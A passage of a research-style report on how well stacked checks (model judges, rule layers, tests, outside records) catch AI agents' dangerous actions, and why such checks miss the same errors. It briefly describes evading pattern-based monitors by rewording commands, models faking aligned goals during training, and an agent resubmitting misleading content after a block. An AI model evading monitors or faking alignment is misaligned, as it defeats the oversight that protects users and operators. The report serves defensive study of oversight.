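Like φ, this number can mislead when the solo rates differ. The checks that miss 2% and 20% would score 1.42 even if the weaker one caught nothing that the stronger one missed. Yang therefore reports each pair's actual score beside its minimum, the score it would get if the misses overlapped completely. The minimums for the two pairs in the table are 1.00 and 1.06, so unequal solo rates don't explain the difference between the pairs' actual scores.

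The other pairs followed the same pattern. Pairs of judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57, with a median φ of 0.34, and the rule layer paired with any one judge scored between 1.80 and 2.13, with a median φ of almost exactly zero. The DeepSeek judge scored 1.31 to 1.43 when paired with each of the other four, so choosing a judge from another company made little difference. Some actions may be harder for every judge. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap this explains ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

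### Is a referral to a person a catch?

The results so far count a referral as a catch. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other checks referred between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 missed eight actions if its referrals count as catches, but 55 if nobody acts on them.

Yang repeated the analysis with referrals counted as misses and lists five conclusions that reversed:

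| | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's solo miss rate | 1.4%, far below the next-best judges at 10.5% | 9.8%, just below the next-best judge at 10.9% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer and a judge did significantly better than two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 caught and the other three judges all missed | 21 | 13 |
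| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better in every row, but "reversed" is a strong word for some of these changes, since GPT-5.5 keeps the lowest miss rate of the four judges and the last row changes only modestly. The φ in the second row is also misleading. GPT-5.5 and Opus had a φ of only 0.25 when referrals counted as catches, yet Opus missed six of the eight actions that GPT-5.5 missed.

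The right way to count depends on what happens after the referral, and Yang had no data on that. A team that knows how its reviewers perform can use a figure between the two extremes:

miss rate = (share let through) + (share referred) × (reviewer's miss rate on referred cases)

If a reviewer missed 20% of the actions that GPT-5.5 referred, the miss rate would be (8 + 0.2 × 47) / 560, or 3.1%. If a payment goes out automatically when nobody replies within an hour, every unanswered referral of a wrong payment counts as a miss. Without data on the reviewers, a team should report both extremes, as Yang does. It should also report how many safe actions the judge refers, because a judge that referred everything would have a miss rate of zero on the lenient count.

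### Accuracy alone doesn't show what a check adds

With referrals counted as misses, all four judges together let through 19 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding the rule layer reduced that to two, although the rule layer alone missed 13.9%, more than three of the judges did. Haiku, one of those three, missed 13.6%.

To compare possible additional checks, Yang started with three judges, found the dangerous actions that all three missed, and counted how many of those each additional check caught. The table adds up the results for all four ways to pick three of the four judges, so one action can count more than once. Referrals count as misses here too.

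| Added check | Solo miss rate | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra patterns for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra cloud patterns reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but didn't help the whole arrangement catch more, because at least one of the three judges already caught each action they added. The blocklist missed most of the dangerous actions but caught a few that three judges had let through. When referrals were counted as catches, the rule layer's lead over a fourth judge was much smaller, with the rule layer adding 31 catches and the fourth judge adding 21.

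This result suggests that a team can choose a check better by collecting the errors its present checks miss and counting how many each candidate catches. It covers only one set of extra patterns, so it doesn't show that improving a rule layer is usually wasted effort.

The team should also count false alarms, because they combine differently from misses. A wrong payment goes out only if every check misses it, but a good payment is stopped if any check flags it. Two checks that each block 5% of good payments will together block between 5% and 10%. Overlap helps here, because the total is lower when both checks block the same good payments.

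### How far the results extend

The rule layer did much better on familiar material. It missed 6.2% of dangerous actions in the set its developers had used to tune it and 6.1% in a second set, but the developers had added rules after seeing some of the cases in the second set. In a third set, on cloud services and other subjects that the default rules didn't target, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. A check with that miss rate could be independent of the judge and still let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge misses.

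Independence may also depend on the material being checked. Yang ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky command-line snippets from another research team. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rule layer's pairs with the judges scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own combined data. The rule layer no longer looked close to independent, though it still overlapped with the judges less than they overlapped with each other.

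Even on the main data, finding no correlation is weaker than showing independence. Before collecting the final set of judge verdicts, Yang set a standard for claiming independence, using an odds ratio. The ratio divides the odds that a judge misses an action the rule layer missed by the odds that it misses one the rule layer caught. A ratio of 1 means no association, and the standard required the plausible range to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs met it. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the range ran from 0.31 to 10 because they shared only two misses, so the data are consistent with either no association or a strong one.

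Yang also did not test an attacker who adapts to the checks. Someone who knows the written patterns can word a dangerous command so that none of them matches, and then only the judge can catch it. The results are therefore more relevant to an agent's own errors than to an agent following hidden instructions in a malicious email. The third test set may also have been easier to judge than real work, because an independent annotator relabelled its 224 original cases and the project discarded the 31 on which the labels disagreed.

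### An unrequested change of model

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for all 112 batches of cases, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. Twelve of these substitutions followed a refusal. Another 36 were visible only in the model name attached to each response, which most teams would never check.

Opus 4.8 supplied the verdicts on 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud set but only 32% in the set used for tuning, so comparing Opus across these sets would partly have meant comparing two models. Yang had planned to keep only the verdicts from the version that answered most batches, which would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions. Yang instead kept all the data and also reported the two versions separately. The rule layer's misses showed no clear correlation with those of either version.

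A judge's solo miss rate can change a lot between versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and objected to 4 of the 379 safe ones. When Yang reran the test with the version fixed at Claude Sonnet 4.6, it missed 21 dangerous actions and objected to 76 safe ones. An earlier collection, also recorded as Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms. Yang delivered the cases differently in the two Sonnet 4.6 collections, so the version number alone doesn't determine how a judge performs. Grouping also matters a little, since about one verdict in ten changed when a judge received cases one at a time instead of in batches.

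The overlap between checks was much more stable. In the repeat with fixed versions, and with referrals counted as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rule layer with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18. A team that relies on a model judge should still log the model name for every response and rerun its set of known errors whenever that name changes.

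## Why separately built checkers fail on the same cases

Two checkers can miss the same wrong payment because it is hard for anyone to judge, as when an invoice shows a dollar sign but doesn't name the currency. They may also miss it because their training data, methods or design are similar, which gives them a weakness that another kind of checker wouldn't have.

If two checkers miss the same errors because they are too alike, a checker that works differently should catch many of those errors. If they miss them because the cases are hard for any checker, another one will struggle too, and the money is better spent on making the cases easier, for example by requiring suppliers to state the currency. In Yang's main tests, a rule layer caught most of the dangerous actions that model judges missed, so many of those actions were probably hard only for language models.

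### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the vote can be far more reliable than any single version. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people mostly used the method only in safety-critical systems because each extra version costs about as much as the first. People are now trying it again because language models write programs cheaply.

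Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

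Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They failed together on 1,255, including two cases where eight programs failed.

Similar teaching at one university doesn't explain the shared faults, because they involved versions from both Virginia and Irvine. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 was right 99.9% of the time overall, but it would have been no use as a check on version 8.

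About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. One of the others was writing y[i] where the program needed y[j], which looks like a slip. One of the shared faults was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle they form is then either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer left out the 180. That is closer to a mistake, because the plan itself was incomplete. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch most of the random faults and leave those that come from typical misconceptions. If the same is true of agents, checkers will overlap more on mistakes than on slips.

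A shared fault doesn't always cause joint failures, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault made each of the four versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one version fail on the same case only eight times. A team therefore can't estimate its joint miss rate by listing the weaknesses its checkers share.

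The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them produced several of the common faults. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. They didn't claim that it never works or that their result extends to all software. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

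### Hard cases are enough to cause joint failures

Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest and got surprisingly similar answers. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that differences in difficulty are enough to make failures coincide, even if the programmers have no contact.

They defined the difficulty of an input, θ, as the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

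joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the programs would fail together at a rate equal to the squared average. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so separately written programs will on average fail together more often than that.

In an invented example, two checkers of the same kind review 1,000 wrong payments. Each misses 5% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group.

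| | Wrong payments | Missed by each checker | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 45 (5%) | 2.25 (5% × 5%) |
| Hard | 100 | 55 (55%) | 30.25 (55% × 55%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 32.5 (3.25%) |

Each checker misses 10% of cases overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same case 1% of the time. The actual rate is 3.25%, and the difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance of the difficulty. The correlation between the misses, φ, is 0.25 over the whole set, although it is zero within each row.

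This happens because the first checker leaves behind a higher proportion of hard cases. They make up 10% of all wrong payments but 55% of those the first checker misses, so the second checker misses 32.5% of the wrong payments that reach it. A third checker of the same kind would miss just over half of the remainder. All three would then miss 1.7% of the wrong payments, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent.

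A low failure rate doesn't make failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which programs fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote would need 17 versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. They also showed that if some inputs cause more than half of the programs to fail, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to fail on those inputs. They chose these distributions as illustrations because nobody had measured real ones.

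The theorem applies to the average over randomly chosen pairs of programs. A particular pair can do much better, since its two programs may happen to fail on completely different inputs. A team still has to measure how often its own programs fail together.

### Different methods have different hard cases

Difficulty also depends on the method. An altered account number is hard to spot for someone who only reads the invoice, but easy for someone who compares it with the supplier register. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that people develop by deliberately different methods. If method A has difficulty θA on an input and method B has difficulty θB, then:

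joint failure rate = (average θA) × (average θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if one method tends to do well where the other does badly, and the pair then performs better than it would if their failures were independent. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood drew the same conclusion from a model of hardware.

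Suppose we replace one of the two checkers with one that compares each payment with the supplier register. The new checker also misses 10% of the wrong payments, but different ones. It misses only 1 of the 100 cases that are hard for the invoice reader, and 99 of the other 900 (11%), perhaps because some register entries are out of date.

joint misses = 100 × 0.55 × 0.01 + 900 × 0.05 × 0.11 = 5.5

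Only 0.55% of the wrong payments now get past both checkers, compared with 3.25% for two invoice readers, although each checker alone is as accurate as before.

The theory is most useful for checks that can each block an action. For some systems that succeed when any one version succeeds, Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide different methods among the versions. They found no similarly simple rule for a two-out-of-three vote.

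Improving two checks after they are built can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more similar. The same could happen if a team revises the instructions of both its model judges after every incident. Each judge may miss fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors still missed may be missed by both.

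### Language models often choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for this overlap in two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's HELM and one from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

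| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. In the paper's regression on HELM, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points of agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 points, sharing an underlying architecture about 8, and higher accuracy about 5.

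A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

The 60% is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. It matters most when a judge solves the task itself and approves any answer that matches its own. Suppose an agent gives 100 wrong answers and the judge gets 40 of the same questions wrong. With 60% agreement, the judge approves 24 of the agent's errors. If it picked at random among three wrong answers on each of those 40 questions, it would approve about 13. Kim and colleagues tested this arrangement by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker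 than the judge, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a finer measure. Kim and colleagues describe it as adjusting for accuracy, treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and using the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar errors.

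Some of this has a fairly innocent explanation. As models improve, they stop making easy errors, and the questions they still get wrong are likely to have an especially tempting wrong answer. An error in the answer key would have the same effect, since two good models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

### How many independent forecasters is a group of models worth?

People often average several forecasts in the hope that the errors will cancel out. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three were in effect one forecaster with some noise.

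That conclusion is too strong, because some of the correlation comes from the way Spiro measured error. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who know nothing might independently give numbers that vary by about 10 percentage points around 50%. If half the events happen, both forecasters will be roughly 50 points too low or 50 points too high on the same questions. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, even though they share no bias.

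Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, avoided this problem by scoring each answer as right or wrong. They converted the correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters. If N forecasters have errors of equal variance σ² and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

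For independent forecasters it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The researchers tested four small open models from different developers. The correlation ρ between different models was 0.40, so ten such forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more has little effect because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here. For copies of the same model, ρ was 0.68, and ten copies were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters.

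These figures may be too pessimistic for other work. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, rather than from real forecasting, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar training data may be especially likely to fail together on this benchmark. The formula also describes an average of opinions, while a wrong payment is stopped if any one check catches it. For Yang's two judges with a φ of 0.43, the formula gives 1.40 forecasters, compared with the 1.32 layers Yang calculated from the judges' joint misses.

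The study's best evidence about causes comes from changing only the training, so the questions can't explain any change in correlation. In one family of models, preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, raised the correlation between copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. But the comparison used copies of a single model, so it doesn't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

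### How much of the agreement is only difficulty?

Kim and colleagues compared the models with a world in which every wrong answer is equally tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this choice of comparison can decide the result. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.) A common baseline uses only the two models' accuracies, p1 and p2, and expects them to be both right or both wrong on this share of questions:

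expected agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 68% of questions. But if both always get the easiest 80% of questions right and the hardest 20% wrong, that figure rises to 100%, even though they share no weakness beyond the hard questions.

Jo and colleagues therefore added difficulty to the baseline, using a model from educational testing called item response theory:

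probability of a correct response = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here Φ converts a number into a probability, d is higher for easier items, and a measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as a difficult item. They then measured how much the models agreed after accounting for ability and difficulty.

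On both HELM and Hugging Face data, most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. This is a serious objection to treating the 60% as proof that models share hidden defects. Most of the overlap may have the same explanation as the overlap between the two invoice readers, whose misses were independent once the easy and hard payments were separated.

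Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real weakness that the models share. Difficulty isn't known in advance, so the researchers have to estimate it from the models' own answers. OpenAI's models looked independent on HELM when the researchers used only those models, but the excess agreement among them reappeared when models from other developers were added.

The researchers found the same thing with programs that use census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty programs of one type, called random forests, looked independent when the researchers analysed them alone, because any case the forests got wrong counted as difficult. Once the analysis included other types of program, some of those cases proved hard mainly for random forests.

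A team could easily make this error with its own judges. For example, its three judges might all do badly on invoices in Polish because they saw little Polish in training. If the team estimates difficulty from those judges, Polish invoices will look hard, even though a clerk who reads Polish would find them easy, and the judges will look independent.

Jo and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible measure of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement, so statistics alone can't settle whether models fail independently. The analyst has to decide what should count as difficulty. On HELM, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were independent or the set was too uniform to show otherwise. On Hugging Face, they concluded that the models do share some weakness. Those models clustered more by developer and model family than by strength in particular subjects.

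### The joint miss rate matters under either explanation

In the example with two invoice readers, adjusting for difficulty reduces the correlation to zero, but 32.5 of the 1,000 wrong payments still go out. The company loses the same amount whatever the cause, so the unadjusted joint miss rate is the figure to use for estimating losses. The adjusted figure helps with choosing a remedy.

To investigate why both checkers missed the same errors, a team can give those errors to a different kind of checker and to a person with the complete file. If the different checker catches them, the original two were too alike, and adding the new one is probably the best remedy. If the person catches them only by using a document the checkers never saw, the checkers need that document. If even the person can't tell whether the payment is right, no choice of checker will help much, but the team could change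 the invoice form or hold such payments until the supplier answers a question.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, mathematically analyse a related distinction between shared failures caused by gaps in the training data and those caused by random choices made during training. Suppose one supplier in 1,000 uses an unusual kind of invoice, and several models learn from the same random sample of 1,000 suppliers. The chance that the sample contains no such supplier is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. With a sample of 3,000, it falls to 5%. If the sample contains none, the models may all fail on these invoices, and retraining them on the same sample won't help because it contains no evidence about them. If the failures come from random choices made during training, however, retraining on the same data may produce a model that gets the case right. The theory concerns simple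 classifiers, and the researchers didn't test it on language models.

### The same question about AI safety techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to seven techniques for making AI systems safe, comparing them against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training. One rewards a model for answers that people prefer, another rewards it for answers that another AI prefers, and the third uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. These three share almost all their failure conditions. For example, a model that only pretends to have the right goals during training might defeat all of them. Techniques that depart further from current training, such as building an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own, seem to fail under different conditions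 but cost more. Dung and Mai rely on argument rather than measured failure rates, and they call their analysis exploratory.

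## Choosing a second check: another model, a rule, a test or an outside record

A useful second check has to differ from the agent it checks in whatever caused the error, whether that was evidence, training or method. If an invoice carries the wrong account number, a short program that looks up the supplier register can do better than a far more capable model that reads only the invoice, because the program has the registered number, which neither the agent nor the model had.

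*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that a maker and a checker can share: training data, the underlying model, the developer's training methods, tools and context, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Using a judge from another company changes the developer's training methods and, at least in part, the underlying model. But the new judge has probably learned from much of the same public text, and it may still read the same invoice as the maker.

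The table compares six checks on this basis. Its entries are general expectations, and some have better evidence than others. An executable test is a program that runs the maker's work and compares the result with an expected one.

| Check | What it has that the maker lacked | Errors it can catch | Errors it shares with the maker | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Only the finished work | Some slips | Misreadings, missing knowledge, false documents | Many, and repeated passes can add more |
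| Same model, fresh context | A view of the work without the earlier reasoning | Slips and lapses that came from clutter | Missing knowledge, false documents | Many |
| Different model | Different training | Some mistakes that came from the maker's training | False documents, common misconceptions | Many, including some from gaps in its own knowledge |
| Rule layer | Exact comparison, and any records it can read | Anything that breaks a written rule | Errors the rules allow | Few if the rules are precise, many if it blocks whatever they don't cover |
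| Executable test | The result of running the work | Results that differ from the expected ones | A misunderstood requirement, if the maker also wrote the test | Few, unless the test is wrong |
| Outside record | A fact from a separate source | False but plausible details | Errors that have reached both sources | More as the record goes out of date |

### A fresh context for the same model

The easiest second check is to ask the same model to review its work, either in the original conversation or in a new session without its earlier reasoning.

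Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared the two. (This is a different Song from the one who led *Aegis*.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, made up of code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Song tried ten review arrangements, each with three reviews of every piece, which makes 900 reviews. The table shows six of the arrangements. Recall is the share of planted errors that a review found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 combines them:

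F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second pass in that conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Same model, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, new session | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, new session | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new session | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

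(Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

A new session raised F1 by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Only a second pass in the original conversation differed significantly from the new session, and it did worse. Telling an agent to check its work again is therefore a poor substitute for a separate check.

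These results are weak evidence against a fresh context. Song dropped one of the three same-conversation runs because its records couldn't be confirmed as unedited model output, and the records for the other same-model reviews are also unverified. More importantly, the errors were planted, not produced by the earlier reasoning in the conversation, so a fresh context had less to fix than it would after a long task in which the agent had lost track of an instruction.

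A fresh session also needs the right inputs. Song's new sessions received only the finished work. A similar arrangement that also included the original request scored lower, at 23.8%, but the difference was not significant. A checker for an agent that takes actions should still receive the request, because without the name of the supplier the user chose, it can't detect that the agent paid a different one. It is better to leave out the agent's explanation of why the payment is correct.

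### A different model finds partly different errors

In Song's data, the best argument for using a different model comes from pairing reviews. In the first run, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.31, clearly above zero but low enough for the second reviewer to be useful. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64 errors, 21 fewer than the mixed pair found with the same number of reviews.

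Part of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude also did unusually well in the first run. It found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three fresh runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30% and 43%.

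Using a different model as the reviewer did not guarantee a better review. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The kind of work also seemed to matter. On code, Claude's fresh sessions had a higher F1 than any other model, 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 at its best. On tutorials, every arrangement with a different model beat every arrangement with the same one. Song didn't test these differences for significance, so they are only a reason for a team to try both kinds of reviewer on its own work.

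Reviewers with different training also raise false alarms of their own. Using a keyword count, Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in 136 of these the reviewer said that a feature or tool didn't exist. An agent that uses a recently released tool may therefore get more objections from an older reviewer. Precision in the table is low partly because the scoring counted real errors that nobody had planted as false alarms.

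### Review can make correct work worse

A reviewer that can rewrite the work may break something that was right. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 116 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. One model wrote a program. A reviewer then read the problem and the draft and returned a final version, without being able to run the code. Hidden tests scored both versions.

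| Writer | Reviewer | Correct drafts | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 72% to 90%, but GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's from 91% to 83%. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with a more elaborate one that failed the tests. Claude alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem against $0.44). If the reviewer is the better model, it may make more sense to give it the task.

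The weaker writer left more errors to fix, so the study can't separate the order of the models from the difference in their ability. The arithmetic applies to any reviewer that edits:

change in success rate = (share of wrong drafts × fix rate) − (share of correct drafts × break rate)

Suppose an agent gets 96% of payments right, and a reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong ones but makes 5% of the right ones wrong. The success rate falls by 1.6 percentage points (0.04 × 0.80 − 0.96 × 0.05 = −0.016). As the agent gets more accurate, the reviewer has to make fewer false corrections for the review to help.

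The instructions may have contributed to the damage, because the reviewer had to return a complete program every time. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether to intervene at all. For payments, it is safer to let the judge hold a payment but not edit it, so that a false alarm delays a correct payment without changing it.

### Do judges favour their own work?

A judge may also score work like its own too highly. Ghanem cites a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models recognise text they have written and favour it. Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' errors are and found that judges also favour models similar to themselves. This is a concern for a team that uses one model family for both the agent and the judge.

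The 2026 code-review results show that this preference needn't stop a model from finding its own errors, though they don't isolate its effect. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong drafts, while Claude fixed 26 of the same drafts. GPT-5.5 also broke 7% of its own correct programs and 12% of Claude's. This could mean that it changed its own work less readily, or that it found Claude's programs harder to follow. Song's planted errors provide little evidence on this question, since the model knew they were wrong when it inserted them.

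Ghanem proposes a ratio that a team can calculate for its own pair:

coincident-failure ratio = (judge's miss rate on the maker's own errors) / (judge's miss rate on errors from elsewhere)

The judge in the earlier example missed 5% of the errors in a general test set but 60% of the agent's own, a ratio of 12. A ratio well above 1 is a good reason to try another judge, although it doesn't show whether the cause is favouritism or ignorance that the two models share. Ghanem suggests checking for favouritism by hiding who wrote the work, but that may not be enough if a model can recognise its own style. A payment consists mostly of an account number and an amount, which have little or no style, so favouritism probably matters more when the judge also reads the agent's written explanation.

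### Rules and a larger judge in radiology

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested a rule layer and a model judge together. Six agents wrote entries in a simulated hospital record, such as a note on whether anyone had told the treating doctor about a finding. Each of the 48 invented cases had a clean version, and 43 also had a version with a misleading statement in one document, such as a letter that named the wrong side of the body. Every agent worked through all 91 versions under three levels of safeguard, making 1,638 runs in total.

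The first level had only ordinary access permissions. The second added 11 rules, which checked, for example, that a cited report was current and that the record supported a claim that someone had made a phone call. The third added a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, which read the proposed entry and all the documents available to the agent. If an entry was blocked, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry up to twice.

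| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error | Blocked actions | Blocks that prevented a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 0 | – |
| Rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Rules and model judge | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Together the two checks removed about a third of the serious errors. The judge accounted for 3.5 percentage points of the reduction and the rules for 2.8. The statistical evidence is weaker for the rules, whose confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. These figures come from an exploratory analysis and are averaged across the six agents, because the effect was too small to measure reliably for any one agent.

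A rule can catch some errors without any medical knowledge. In one run, a scan had found a blood clot in a patient's lung, and the record contained no sign that anyone had told the treating doctor. The agent's summary of the scan also listed a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray, which it marked as already communicated. A reader could have concluded that someone had passed on the scan's results too. A rule blocked the X-ray entry because it cited a report from a different examination.

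The same rules can't detect when a properly filed letter names the wrong lung. With both checks in place, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document still ended in a serious error. The agents had usually opened that document whether or not they went on to make an error, and 58% of their seriously wrong written statements cited it. The agents seem to have read the misleading statement and treated it as true, and the judge read the same statement.

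To test whether a better judge would help, Eminovic and colleagues replaced Gemma with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents. Serious errors rose by an estimated 2.1 percentage points, but the interval ran from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 8.4, so a modest improvement remains possible. Claude blocked 135 actions, compared with Gemma's 240, and a similar share of its blocks were justified. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors came from false statements that looked well supported, which would explain why a more capable model reading the same documents didn't catch them.

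About two-thirds of all blocks were unnecessary. Half of the unnecessary blocks from the rules alone came from one default, which rejected any status claim that no rule covered. The share of justified blocks also varied widely by agent, from 4 of 35 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 11 of 15 for Gemma, so a team can't assume that a rule layer tuned on one agent will be equally precise on another.

The false alarms didn't measurably reduce the share of tasks that agents completed correctly, because the agents could revise their entries. But if a person had to handle each block, 595 blocks in 546 runs would be a lot of work. A serious error remained in 24% of the runs that had a justified block, for example because the agent deleted the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

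### Tests and written specifications

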